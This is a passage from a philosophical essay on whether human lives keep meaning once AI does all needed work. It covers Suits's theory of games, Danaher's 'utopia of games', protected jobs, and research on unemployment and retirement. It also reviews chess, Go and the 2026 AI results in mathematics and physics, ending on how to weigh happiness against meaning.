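Stevenson's short formula and Bramble's theory both require a counterfactual difference. Their defenders have to explain why something that would have happened but didn't should make a rescue less meaningful. Metz's ditch doesn't help them, because that example depends on whether the ditch actually stopped a flood. Defenders also have to say what they are comparing the world with. The surgeon makes almost no difference if she is removed from a single operation, a difference of ten operations a week if she is removed from the profession, and a third amount if her career is compared with her next-best career.

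*All Play and No Work?* claims that AI's mere existence would undermine human research. This seems to assume that research must make a difference to be meaningful, unless the claim is based on the idea that research has to be a real attempt to find something out. A machine that nobody switches on can't affect what a researcher causes, only whether the result depended on her.

Danaher's argument, as he states it, requires only that a meaningful activity cause its outcome. He therefore has to show that machines will actually replace people, which is more likely in finding cures than in comforting friends.

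Wolf requires participation that goes reasonably well. *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* points out that what she calls projects include "ongoing activities and involvements" as well as tasks with a goal, which fits the father and the cellist. But it also says that three kinds of project are especially prominent in her account: making art, adding to knowledge and improving the welfare of people or animals. At least the last two aim at a result, and participating in such projects seems to require more than being active. A man who keeps combing the woods for a lost child after hearing that she is safe at home is as active as before, but there is no longer a search for him to participate in. Wolf's defender therefore has to explain what makes research worth doing once the answers are known.

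Metz, who also requires participation, can answer that understanding a fundamental truth is itself a way of engaging with it. He still has to explain to Landau why a student who struggles to understand relativity has a less meaningful life than Einstein. Bostrom's theory of purpose doesn't require results, so he has to show that people could have strong enough reasons to devote themselves to things nobody needs.

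Of the three requirements, making a counterfactual difference seems the hardest to defend. The surgeon and the alto both seem to do something meaningful, and the meaning of the surgeon's operation doesn't come from a stranger's place in a queue. But participation alone isn't always enough. It is enough for the alto, because she came to sing, but not for the man in the woods, who came to find a child. Most work is closer to his case, since nobody would set out to mend a boiler that AI had already mended.

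## Can freely chosen challenges replace projects that are needed?

Plenty of people still climb mountains when a helicopter could take them to the top, even though they have no task to do there. This makes climbing different from mending a boiler. If such challenges can give life meaning, people in the contented future need never run short of meaning, because they can always invent more challenges. Danaher and Lederman both take this idea from the philosopher Bernard Suits.

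### What makes something a game

Suits's *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978) is a dialogue about the insect in Aesop's fable who plays all summer and so has nothing to eat in winter. Aesop's story is a warning against idleness, but Suits makes the Grasshopper a hero who would rather die than work.

The book relies on a four-part definition of a game from *The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973). A game has a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Players may use only certain means, such as golf clubs. The rules forbid easier means, such as dropping the ball in by hand. Players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible. Suits also defines playing a game more briefly as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

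Suits illustrates the players' attitude with two travellers, Smith and Jones, who are both going from A to C. A rule forbids them to pass through B, although B is safe and on the quickest route. Smith wants to hear a concert at C, so he wants the rule abolished. Jones wants to keep it, because he is racing a man called Robinson to C without going through B. A machine that could put anyone at C instantly would help Smith a great deal but would not help Jones at all. AI in the contented future is like that machine, and people who followed Suits's advice would live like Jones.

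Suits thought people play games to develop abilities they can't easily use in ordinary life. Someone who loves running can run for a bus, but only when they are late, and a good golf swing is no use outside golf. So games offer something that useful work doesn't, even when there is plenty of useful work to do.

### Why Suits thought only games would be left

The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes the Grasshopper's case against work, which is that prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, such as survival. They also try to make as few of these sacrifices as possible, ideally none. If they succeeded completely, nobody would have to work, and people would need something else to do.

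*Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke 2019) explains Suits's imagined world, in which machines that respond to people's thoughts do all the work, everyone gets along, there is nothing left to discover and nobody makes art. People would then be like Alexander the Great, in despair because he had no more worlds to conquer. Suits argued that only games would still require enough effort to make life worth living, and concluded that a life spent playing games is the ideal of existence.

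This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as strong as its claim that no other outlets for effort remain. In the contented future, people still quarrel and make up, paint pictures and study what AI has discovered, so games would be one outlet among several.

Yorke thinks the argument fails even for Suits's own utopia. People who had never needed to do anything would live so differently from us that we can't know what their games would be like, so we have no good reason to believe that playing them is the best possible life. They also might not be playing games at all. A game has to be voluntary and its obstacles unnecessary, but Suits's utopians grow up with nothing else to do, and obstacles they can't live without hardly seem unnecessary.

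Suits himself expected some people to go mad or die of boredom once their work disappeared. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) describes the choice he leaves readers as one between delusion and oblivion, because people might be able to bear a life of games only if they didn't realise they were playing. The article also presents Deborah Vossen's suggestion that being "in the zone" could make such a life meaningful. Absorption would help with the boredom, but people can be absorbed in an activity and still wonder afterwards what it was for.

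### Danaher's utopia of games

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher proposes a "utopia of games" that meets three conditions. The stakes are trivial, so nobody's survival depends on the games and they add nothing of great value to the world. The players know this, because Danaher doesn't want anyone to be deluded. And the games don't depend on any particular technology, so people could play them on a chessboard or a football pitch as well as in virtual reality.

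Suits's definition of a game doesn't require players to know they are playing one. Yorke recounts Suits's example of a businessman, J. B. Lovegold, who realises that he has been keeping a weak competitor in business because he enjoys the contest. Lovegold had been playing a game for over a year without knowing it. Nobody in Danaher's utopia could discover this about their own life.

Danaher expects games to give people plenty to plan and decide, as well as chances to be brave, generous and fair. He concedes that games wouldn't solve the severance problem, so players would have to accept it.

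Danaher draws on Thomas Hurka to explain why it is worth achieving something trivial. Cordasco and Véliz (2025) explain in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* that Hurka finds two values in games. The first is achievement, which comes from doing something difficult, whatever the goal. The second is wanting to do something because of what makes it good, as people do when they play a game because it is hard. Golfers could aim at a post instead of a hole and lose nothing of value, because the value is in the process.

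If Hurka is right, AI doesn't reduce this kind of value. It can produce any result people want, but that doesn't make chess any easier for the person playing it. On the view that Danaher developed with Nyholm, however, an achievement is greater when its result is more valuable, so achievements in trivial games would be fairly minor.

### Sisyphus and the million failures

Knell and Rüther test Danaher's proposal with a new version of the Sisyphus story. The gods let the stone roll down a million times, but on the next climb it stays at the top. Sisyphus now has a goal he can reach and a huge artificial obstacle in his way. Knell and Rüther say his task therefore fits the definition of a game, but they doubt that it has become meaningful.

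Sisyphus's task doesn't quite fit Suits's definition, because the gods condemned him to it and he has no easier method to refuse. But suppose he volunteered, could have used a crane, and pushes the stone by hand because he wants to find out whether he can keep going. At one climb a day, he will need more than 2,700 years. Most of us would still find this a rather pointless way to spend them. If so, an activity can satisfy the definition and take enormous effort without being meaningful.

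Whether the same is true of chess or climbing depends on why Sisyphus's task seems pointless. One reason is that it produces nothing useful, which is also true of most chess games. But Sisyphus also has nothing to learn. He pushes the same stone up the same slope, and on the last climb it will stay up however well he pushed it before. A chess player has to understand the position or she loses, and next year she may see things she misses now. A climber has to read the rock, judge the weather and trust whoever is holding the rope. Hurka thinks an achievement is greater when many different steps have to fit together, and pushing a stone involves very few. So someone can agree with Knell and Rüther about Sisyphus and still agree with Metz that chess can make a grandmaster's life meaningful.

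Knell and Rüther's main complaint, which doesn't depend on the example of Sisyphus, is that Danaher's players add nothing of great value to the good, the true or the beautiful and, knowing this, can't reasonably be trying to. The achievement gap and the striving gap would therefore both remain. Knell and Rüther accept that games can help people flourish, but they treat meaning as a separate value. They also consider whether play could be a further source of meaning, but doubt that it is equivalent to helping people, doing science or making art.

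This is a fair criticism of the utopia as Danaher defines it, but the games people actually play are often less trivial than his definition requires. Hurka (2015), in *On Judged Sports*, argues that figure skating is both a game and a performance. The skaters' goal is to skate beautifully, and the triple jumps they have to include make this harder. Beauty is valuable whether or not anyone has made it the goal of a game. A climber who gets to know a mountain over many years likewise learns something true about the world. So a game can contain what Knell and Rüther are looking for, although Suits's definition doesn't guarantee it.

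### Challenges that AI could end at any moment

In a future where people are contented, AI could also design their games. Hammerton reports that Bostrom uses the term "artificial purpose" for engaging challenges that AI sets for people, whose abilities technology may have enhanced. A passage from Bostrom, quoted by Elysian Press, helps explain why he calls this purpose. In it, you are given a briefcase with two buttons, one that would devastate the world and one that would bring about utopia. Your choice gives your life an enormous impact, but your life might still have very little purpose, because purpose may require continued effort. Conversely, someone who devoted years to a hard game might have a purpose without much impact.

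Lederman prefers "artificial projects" to "games", because Suits's idea covers many things that people wouldn't ordinarily call games, including the race to the South Pole. His examples of projects that people value whether or not they meet a need include learning a piano piece and training for a marathon. A reader objected that most people, unlike academics, can't find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics may be worse than other people at finding meaning this way, because they love their jobs and look to work for value. He added that rock climbing is part of who he is, although he isn't particularly good at it.

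A challenge could still feel real even if AI could end it at any moment, since people can already end most of the challenges they set themselves. A golfer can pick up the ball, and a runner can cut across the infield. Lederman knows of nobody who gave up the high jump because mechanical flight was invented. On Suits's definition, a game's rules forbid easier ways of reaching the goal, so an easier way has to exist.

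AI would reduce the danger of freely chosen challenges more than their difficulty. Robert Falcon Scott died on his way back from the South Pole. Someone who retraced his route in a future run by AI would get just as cold and tired, but would know that AI could rescue them within minutes. Even if they made it a rule that calling for help ended the attempt, they would still know that help was available. The journey would be less heroic than Scott's because they would be risking much less, but it could still be just as difficult, and difficulty is what Hurka values.

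A challenge would stop being real if AI made sure people succeeded. A small child who beats her uncle at cards is proud of winning until she finds out that he let her win. An AI that set challenges for people's benefit might have a similar reason to make a climb slightly easier for someone having a bad week. If people suspected this, they could no longer be sure they had achieved anything. Artificial purpose therefore requires an AI that will let people fail, even when failure makes them unhappy for a while.

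### Jobs kept for the worker's sake

A job protected from AI is supposed to make people feel useful, much as a rigged game makes them feel capable. Cordasco and Véliz ask whether society could preserve people's self-esteem by keeping AI out of certain jobs. They define self-esteem as the ability to take pride in one's attainments or advantages. One of their examples is a janitor who is proud of supporting his family. A policy keeps his job for him, even though AI would do it better and a basic income would provide for his family if he stopped.

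The janitor still cleans the building and earns his wages. But he knows he has the job as a favour, and Cordasco and Véliz argue that he can't take the same pride in it and may even find it humiliating. Tasioulas (2024), in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, similarly compares protected jobs to the unnecessary jobs the Soviet government created.

Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-esteem is valuable in itself only if it rests on beliefs that track the truth. If the janitor kept his pride by persuading himself that AI isn't as good as he is, he would be treating self-esteem as a mere means to happiness, like a person who enters Nozick's experience machine. If a country halted AI development, nobody would know for certain that machines would have overtaken them, so people could be proud of their work without deceiving themselves. But Cordasco and Véliz think such a ban is unrealistic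 and would demand too much by making people give up AI's benefits.

Cordasco and Véliz's argument rests on imagined cases, not on studies of people in protected jobs, and it is more convincing for some kinds of pride than for others. A radiologist who is proud of saving lives would have reason to campaign for a machine that detects cancer better than she does, even if she lost her job to it. But Sherlock Holmes could still enjoy solving a difficult case and be proud of a skill that few other people have. Cordasco and Véliz accept this. A protected worker can therefore still be proud of doing something well, though not of being needed.

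Chosen games mostly avoid this problem. A protected job involves pretence because its point is supposed to be a clean building or an early diagnosis, and everyone knows of a better way to get it. Marathon runners don't pretend that running is the best way to travel 42 kilometres, so knowing about faster ways doesn't spoil their pride. But the janitor lost the pride of providing for his children, and a marathon doesn't give that back.

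Cordasco and Véliz themselves think a life made up entirely of games might feel somewhat empty, since helping others may be the most important source of self-esteem. They would combine play with a "life of excellence", in which people try to be excellent friends, relatives and citizens, for instance by serving in citizens' assemblies. In the contented future, serving in an assembly could be another protected job, because AI would make better decisions. It would be more than that if people cared about governing themselves and not only about the quality of decisions.

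People can't turn every activity that used to be necessary into a game. The medical researcher could avoid looking up AI's results and try to work them out herself, as people do a crossword without checking the solution. If she enjoys the puzzle, this may be good for her, but it does nothing for her patients. A father who made bath time needlessly difficult because he enjoyed the challenge would be making it worse for his daughter. Yorke notes that Suits himself later called game playing a bad guide to moral conduct, because people who treat their goals in life as goals in a game trivialise them.

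### Whether the quartet is a game

Nobody ever needed the cellist to play, so her quartet is a freely chosen challenge, but it isn't obviously a game. If she wants to hear the music, she has chosen the hard way, because a recording would be easier and sound better. But a recording can't help if what she wants is to play the music herself. In that case, the passage she has been stuck on since spring is part of what she wants to play, and it is difficult without anyone having invented a rule to make it so. Suits treated figure skating as a performance, not a game, and would probably have said the same about a quartet, though by Hurka's reasoning it could be both.

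Whatever we call it, she gets a lot from the quartet. She gets better at the cello, decides for herself how to spend her mornings, sees her friends every Sunday and enjoys herself. An objective list theorist would say that skill, autonomy and company make her life go better, and a hedonist would say that the enjoyment does.

A woman who plays music with three friends could get much the same benefits from an online game that AI had designed to suit the four of them. Critics of games would see a large difference between the music and the game. For Wolf, meaning requires something worth loving, and for Knell and Rüther it requires something good, true or beautiful. The music meets both requirements even when amateurs play it, but the game might meet neither. The difference is smaller on Danaher's original theory, because four people playing for their own pleasure don't bring about much of value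 in the world, whether they play music or the game.

If she could acquire the difficult passage overnight, practising would become an unnecessary obstacle in Suits's sense. She could refuse, as a climber refuses a helicopter, and keep practising. But if her friends took the shortcut, they would have to wait for her at the same bar of the music every Sunday. Golfers avoid this problem because they all agree not to carry the ball to the hole, and the four players would need a similar agreement about how they learn their parts.

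## What is known about people who are not needed or whom machines outdo

Many people already live without paid work, and others practise skills at which machines beat everyone, so we can compare their experience with the imagined cases. Chan and colleagues bring together research on five groups who don't work or don't have to: unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, citizens of the Gulf states and spouses who live on a partner's income. Most of these people still have someone who needs them, so they aren't redundant in the way everyone in the contented future would be.

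### People without work

Unemployment changes how people judge their lives more than how they feel from day to day. Some research finds that unemployed people's average mood is about as good as that of people with jobs, because many people don't much enjoy working and those without jobs have more time for leisure. But unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives, and their mental health suffers more the longer they are out of work. Studies of plant closures, in which people lose their jobs regardless of their health or attitude, suggest that job loss causes much of this. In Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, mortality among people who lost their jobs this way was 79% higher in the year of the closure and still 11% higher 20 years later.

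The psychologist Marie Jahoda proposed that a job gives people five things besides money: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and collective purpose, meaning a part in goals beyond their own. In a study of unemployed Australians that tested this idea, money worries predicted well-being best, but status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it. In the contented future nobody has money worries, and people can get time structure and some status from a choir or a football club. Collective purpose would be harder to replace if people want to share in goals that somebody needs them to achieve.

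Some of the harm seems to come from other people's expectations. In Germany, unemployed people became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and counted as pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. The need for their work didn't change either, so being unneeded can't explain the dissatisfaction that went away. They had probably been ashamed of being jobless at an age when people are expected to work.

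Retirement looks far less harmful than unemployment. More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that about 70% felt much the same as before, 25% got worse and then recovered, and 5% improved. It included only people who survived for about eight years after retiring, which may make its results look too positive. However, *Paradox of life after work*, a review of 19 studies, found that nine linked retirement to lower life satisfaction, six linked it to higher satisfaction and four found no clear link.

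Chan and colleagues report what lottery winners do, not how they feel. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of winners kept working, although the average prize in one of the American studies was $7.2 million. Many used the money to work more flexibly. Swedish winners, for example, took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or if they already had a rewarding job. Most people who could afford to stop working don't, so they must be getting something from work besides money. It needn't be meaning, since they might stay for the company or out of habit.

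The Gulf states come closest to a whole society whose government provides for its citizens. In 2001, most of them employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, in jobs that were secure, well paid and often undemanding. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees. This is weak evidence against Cordasco and Véliz's suggestion that people would find it humiliating to hold a job that exists for their benefit. The high pay and light workload could explain the result, and many of these employees may have thought their work was necessary. The surveys also did not measure pride or purpose.

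### Retirement and the sense of purpose

Of the five groups, Chan and colleagues discuss sense of purpose mainly in retirees. Older studies found that retired people report somewhat less purpose than people who still work. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, found the same in a sample of 558 people from Hawaii, except that partly retired people reported about as much purpose as those still working. But people may retire because they are ill or grieving, or because their work has already stopped seeming worthwhile, so retirement could look harmful in such comparisons even if it did no harm.

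In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) dealt with this problem by using the ages at which Americans can claim a public pension. Americans can claim a reduced pension from 62 and a full one from an age between 65 and 67, depending on when they were born, and many retire when they reach these ages. In surveys of 8,113 Americans, who answered the same questions two or three times at four-year intervals, turning 62 raised the probability of having retired by about 17 percentage points, and reaching the age for a full pension raised it by another 10. A person's sense of purpose can't affect when they reach these ages, so the researchers used these jumps to separate the effect of retiring from the effects of whatever makes people want to retire. They also allowed for gradual changes with age.

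The result depended heavily on the method, as these estimates show. They are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores typically vary.

| Comparison | Difference in sense of purpose |
|---|---|
| Retired people with working people at one time | −0.21 |
| The same people before and after retiring | −0.08 |
| Retirement prompted by reaching a pension age | +0.32 |

The last figure is a gain of about 0.3 points on the survey's six-point scale. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.57, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The gain was clear during the first four years of retirement. Between four and eight years, the estimate was still positive but too imprecise to show whether any gain remained.

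This method measures the effect only on people who retire because they have reached a pension age, and they aren't typical. Those who did so at 62 were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, and 48% less likely to have had above-median earnings. Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that purpose improved because people of lower social and economic status left jobs they disliked. That is plausible, but they inferred it from who retired at 62 and didn't compare how much purpose people gained after leaving good and bad jobs. A surgeon who loved operating might still lose a great deal of purpose by retiring.

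Danaher could welcome this finding, since he thinks many people would live better without paid work, but it doesn't resolve his worry about what would come next. A retired cleaner is no longer needed at the office, but her daughter may need her to collect the children from school, and her neighbour may need a lift to the hospital. She may feel more purpose because she has time for people who need her more than her employer did, whereas in the contented future AI would do the school run as well as the cleaning.

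The survey measured purpose by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life". The study is therefore good evidence that some people feel more purpose after they retire. It doesn't show that their lives have more meaning, since Wolf and Metz hold that such feelings can be mistaken.

### Choosing to stop

People who choose to stop working do much better than people who have to. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced to retire, for example by illness or the loss of a job. *Retirement as risk or relief?* reports that people who retired voluntarily became more satisfied with their lives, whether they retired at 61, 65 or 69, while those who retired involuntarily were less satisfied and had more symptoms of depression. *Leaving the labor market* cites research by Bonsang and Klein in which involuntary retirement also reduced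 life satisfaction sharply, but voluntary retirement made almost no difference to it. Involuntary retirees are also ill more often, which must explain part of the difference. According to Chan and colleagues, though, a difference in well-being remains after accounting for health, income and type of job.

Mothers show a similar pattern. One study found that their well-being depended most on whether they had the work arrangement they wanted. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worse even than those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home. Small children need their mothers about as much as anybody needs anyone, so being needed isn't enough to make people content. We can't tell from the study whether these mothers found what they were doing meaningful, and some may have been unhappy but sure that it was.

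Living on someone else's income also makes people vulnerable. Women with their own money find it easier to leave unhappy marriages. After a divorce past age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%. This is a good reason to be careful about depending on AI, but it concerns power and security, and those problems are assumed to be solved in the contented future.

Choice could matter so much for at least two reasons. People who choose to retire usually have something they would rather do, and they can wait until they are ready. People who lose their jobs also lose their say over what happens to them, which is bad in itself. If AI made human work unnecessary within a few years, most people would resemble those who lose their jobs, because they would have had no choice. We should expect many of them to become less satisfied with their lives, even if they had plenty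 of money and were as cheerful from day to day as before.

Their grandchildren wouldn't have lost jobs they cared about, so we can learn little about them from studies of forced retirement. But unlike today's retirees and lottery winners, they couldn't choose to do something that somebody needs. A nurse who wins the lottery and takes six months off can go back to a ward where patients need care. Perhaps people enjoy not having to work partly because they could still be useful if they wanted to. If so, their contentment is a poor guide to how people would feel without that option.

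What people do after leaving work also matters. Chan and colleagues report that volunteering can increase older people's life satisfaction and sense of purpose. The benefit is greater when volunteers feel appreciated, and even an hour a week makes a difference. This is encouraging for Knell and Rüther's proposal that everyone should have a small job caring for or teaching others, since people may need only a little of such work. Too much of it can be harmful. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, but those who bring up their grandchildren tend to be more stressed and have worse well-being.

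Volunteers might not feel appreciated for long if everyone knew that AI would do the job better. Hobbies are less exposed to this problem. People who have them tend to have better mental health in old age, and older Americans report more purpose at times when they take part in more leisure activities. Purposeful people may be more likely to sign up for things, so this link doesn't prove that hobbies give people purpose. But it gives some support to the view that the cellist's Sundays can do for her what a job does for other people.

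Everyone in these studies lives among people who are still needed, so we can't learn from them what life would be like if nobody were. This could make the results too gloomy. A British study found that unemployment did less psychological harm to people whose partners, or many of whose neighbours, were also out of work. If everyone were redundant, there would be no reason to be ashamed of it. But the results could also be too hopeful. Many people see retirement as a reward for a working life, and a retired bus driver can be content to do nothing useful because she did her share for 40 years. The first generation in the contented future could think of themselves that way, but people born later would have no working life to retire from.

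### What workers expect from AI

AI hasn't yet made most people redundant at work, so research on AI and meaningful jobs is mostly about how exposed jobs are to AI and what people expect it to do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* found that the jobs easiest to automate no longer tend to be the less satisfying and meaningful ones. But it gives each of its 417 occupations a single score that averages satisfaction and meaning, so it can't show whether AI threatens work that people find meaningful but don't enjoy. We would want to know that to tell a threat to meaning from a threat to happiness.

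*AI in the Workplace* reports interviews with 24 people, eight each from information technology, restaurants and bars, and medicine. Most of the doctors expected their work to stay meaningful, as did six of the technology workers, who thought of AI as a tool that would make them more efficient. The other two technology workers feared that it might take their jobs. Five of the restaurant and bar staff found their work meaningful and expected it to remain so, mainly because they would still meet and talk to customers. The other three found their jobs dull and expected no change.

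Some workers in the study worried about losing company. One restaurant worker said the point of working together is to talk and laugh, which you can't do with a machine. Technology workers and doctors also thought other people might respect them less, because the public would wrongly assume that AI did most of their work. But restaurant staff hoped to gain status by working with advanced technology. None of these expectations is about whether the work would still make a difference, though most of the people in medicine and technology who called their jobs meaningful mentioned their work's effect on patients, society or users.

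The researchers interviewed people between January and April 2024 and let them imagine any AI they liked. Nearly everyone imagined a helper that summarised meetings, carried plates or fetched patients' records. Their confidence is reasonable if AI stays in that role, but they weren't picturing a machine that could do their whole job better than they could.

*AI in the Workplace* also describes an earlier study of customer service staff whose employer automated the simplest enquiries. The staff then spent more of their time supporting upset customers, which made their work more meaningful to them. But they were less satisfied, because the easy enquiries had given them a break. Critics of the contented future fear the reverse, that automation will make life more pleasant but less meaningful. Automation could make this work more meaningful because there were still customers the machine couldn't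 help.

### Chess and Go

Chess players have lived with superior machines for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and free software now beats every human player easily. Kasparov kept competing until 2005, and other people kept playing too. The website Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members. The machines clearly haven't put people off the game, although much of that membership is due to the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* rather than to the machines.

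Lee Sedol, who had been among the best Go players in the world, lost four out of five games to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the top player, there would still be an opponent nobody could beat, and later told the *New York Times* that he had become unable to enjoy the game. Most other professionals kept playing, and many now use AI to study.

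Lee's reaction makes sense if his goal was to be the best, since AI means no human can now achieve that. It doesn't affect the goal of an amateur who wants to beat her brother-in-law. This supports Amodei's view that few people need to be the best at something to find it worthwhile, and suggests that those who do may suffer badly.

Chess provides much less evidence about being needed than about being outdone, because nobody ever needed a chess move. Tournaments and websites also forbid computer help, so players still face human opponents and have to think for themselves. Scientists can't forbid AI help without keeping answers from people who want them.

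### Mathematicians and physicists

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had to face being outdone by machines. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written papers that solved more than 300 open problems, the Chinese site Huxiu reports in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). Some mathematicians stayed up all night reading them, afraid that their long-standing research plans had become worthless. Fields Medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin said the papers had almost flattened his field. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years and was widely considered the most important problem in mathematics.

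The mathematicians who couldn't sleep seem to have been like Andy in Thomas's example, who wants to find the cure himself. If they had only wanted to know the answers, they should have been delighted. The physics blog 4gravitons predicts a series of "quieter, more personal AI apocalypses", in which people feel that their own world is ending and have to work out how to go on. It says many mathematicians are now considering that possibility for themselves.

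Metz and Lederman would point out that mathematicians can still understand what AI has proved. For now, this is difficult. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that a theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together is mathematically well defined. According to Huxiu, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and the committee of experts who endorsed it said they had needed AI to digest the computer-checked version and didn't fully understand it. Another team, which was using Claude on the same problem, said people can only read such a manuscript with AI. These comments date from the first few weeks, and mathematicians have often taken years to absorb and simplify a difficult proof. With AI to teach them, they might eventually understand more mathematics than they could have worked out alone.

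Physicists have reacted more calmly, though not all of them. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, writes about Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru. Raju and his colleagues asked other physicists for problems they had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for less than $3 each, and found mistakes in some of the human solutions. Raju slept badly for a couple of nights because he was astonished, excited and afraid.

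Another physicist, Emre Onur Kahya, had spent a year on 500 pages of calculations for his doctorate. Claude reproduced the core of the thesis in ten hours. Huxiu reports that Claude also found errors, though none that changed the conclusions, and that Kahya publicly asked what the point of academic toil would be from now on. Besides getting the result, he presumably learned how to think about quantum gravity, and he still has that ability. The question is harder for someone deciding whether to start such a year of work now.

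Senior physicists seem to be using AI without much anguish. Andreas Karch, at the University of Texas, told Kagan-Kans that he keeps AI agents running almost 24 hours a day and has AI check one of his old papers for mistakes every day. Daniel Harlow, who studies black holes at MIT, says in the Huxiu article that most of his work is figuring out what to do, and that he may be 95% finished by the time he can start calculating. An AI that only calculates therefore leaves him nearly all of his job. Computers can also quickly check a mathematician's proof, but they can't check whether a theory of quantum gravity describes the real world.

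Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind made a similar case at a meeting covered by Physics World. Speaking for himself, he said that asking questions is the essence of good physics and "at least so far, 100% our domain". He finds a role for physicists in something AI can't yet do well, but in the contented future AI would ask better questions too. His confidence shows that people can lose a large part of their work and keep their sense of purpose, as long as they think the most important part is still theirs.

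In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), Yale physicist Sarah Demers says physicists should work out what is enduring about the practice of physics, because that part doesn't change with AI. Physicists could carry on with it in the contented future if the enduring part is the attempt to understand nature, but not if it is the attempt to discover what nobody knows. A second Huxiu article, *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), reports that physicists are clearly divided over whether they would give up physics done by humans in exchange for the answers.

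All this comes from a small number of people, most of them eminent, who spoke to journalists or posted online within weeks of the events. Nobody has surveyed mathematicians or physicists before and after the results of 2026 to find out whether they feel less purpose. Those most upset were also the most likely to make news. Some of the distress was about careers, which would matter much less to people with guaranteed incomes.

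Younger physicists have more to lose. Students have traditionally developed their intuition and judgement by doing long calculations, and Raju has stopped taking on new doctoral students for now. Harlow can leave the calculations to AI because he already knows which questions are worth asking. A student who starts today might never learn to judge that, and would then miss the part of physics that Ginsberg says is still left to people.

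## How much would a loss of meaning matter if people stayed happy?

A student who never learns which questions in physics are worth asking might still be perfectly happy. Suppose everyone in the contented future is like that student, with less meaning in their lives than people have now but at least as much happiness. Suppose too that the sceptics are wrong and meaning is a separate value. If happiness stayed the same, the change would be for the worse, because nothing would make up for the lost meaning. But AI that cured diseases and ended poverty would probably make people happier, so we need to know whether extra happiness can compensate for the loss.

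### Three ways to combine the two values

One alternative to the contented future is a frozen future, in which people stop developing AI at today's level and keep their useful work, along with the illness and poverty that make much of it useful. Another is a shared future, in which AI does most things but people keep it out of nursing and teaching. The table gives made-up scores for an average person's life in each.

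| Future | Happiness | Meaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Shared | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Contented | 10 | 3 | 13 |

Someone who adds the scores will choose the contented future. Someone who holds that no amount of happiness makes up for a meaning score below, say, 4 would reject the contented future and choose the shared one, which has the higher total of the remaining two. Someone who ranks meaning above any amount of happiness would choose the frozen future, even if happiness in the contented future were 1,000.

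Adding looks like the most natural approach, but it requires an exchange rate between meaning and happiness, and the one-to-one rate in the table is only an assumption. If a unit of meaning is worth more than 1.5 units of happiness, the shared future moves above the contented one. If it is worth more than 2, the frozen future ranks first. So people who agree that we should add can still disagree about how to rank the three futures.

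According to Hammerton, Bostrom argues in *Deep Utopia* that even if life in a solved world were short of meaning, it might be rich enough in other ways to make up for that. People could have intense experiences of beauty, and technology could enhance their minds so that these experiences fully engaged their intellect and emotions. Hammerton complains that Bostrom suggests this but doesn't defend an account of how to weigh the different values in a life. Without such an account, we can't tell whether these experiences would make up for the missing meaning.

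The complaint is fair, though hardly anyone else has given an exchange rate between happiness and meaning either. Dutch adults rated a happy life as somewhat more important than a meaningful one, but the survey didn't ask how much happiness they would give up for a little more meaning. Bostrom can also reply without a rate. He thinks, as do Knell and Rüther, that close attention to something beautiful is itself a source of meaning. If so, rich experience would add meaning as well as happiness, and happiness would have less lost meaning to make up for.

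If a minimum level of meaning is required, no amount of happiness can make up for a life with no meaning at all, but people who have plenty of meaning can still trade some of it for comfort. The cut-off is hard to justify, though, because a small fall across it, from 4.1 to 3.9, would matter enormously, while a fall from 6 to 4.1 could be a fair exchange for more happiness. The minimum also makes more sense for individuals than for averages. In a contented future with an average score of 3, a father with a close family might have 6 and an engineer who lived for his work might have 1.

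Ranking meaning above happiness is the hardest of the three to accept. Metz thinks meaning can be worth dying for, but that would show only that a lot of meaning can outweigh a lot of happiness. Under this ranking, the smallest gain in meaning would outweigh any amount of happiness. We would have to leave millions of people with migraines if curing them made one neurologist's life slightly less meaningful and nobody's life more meaningful.

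Wolf's view doesn't fit any of these rules, because she thinks there may be no answer to whether a more meaningful life is better than a more pleasant one. If there is no answer, the futures in the table might have no overall ranking, but we could still say what each one lacks.

### Lederman on grief and compensation

Lederman disagrees with "hardline pessimists", his term for people who believe that nothing could make up for the loss of needed work. He also considers it a loss and finds their view appealing, but he thinks they overlook how bad most work is. He mentions Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that would leave him time for himself. In 2021 Luo wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", which resonated with overworked young people across China.

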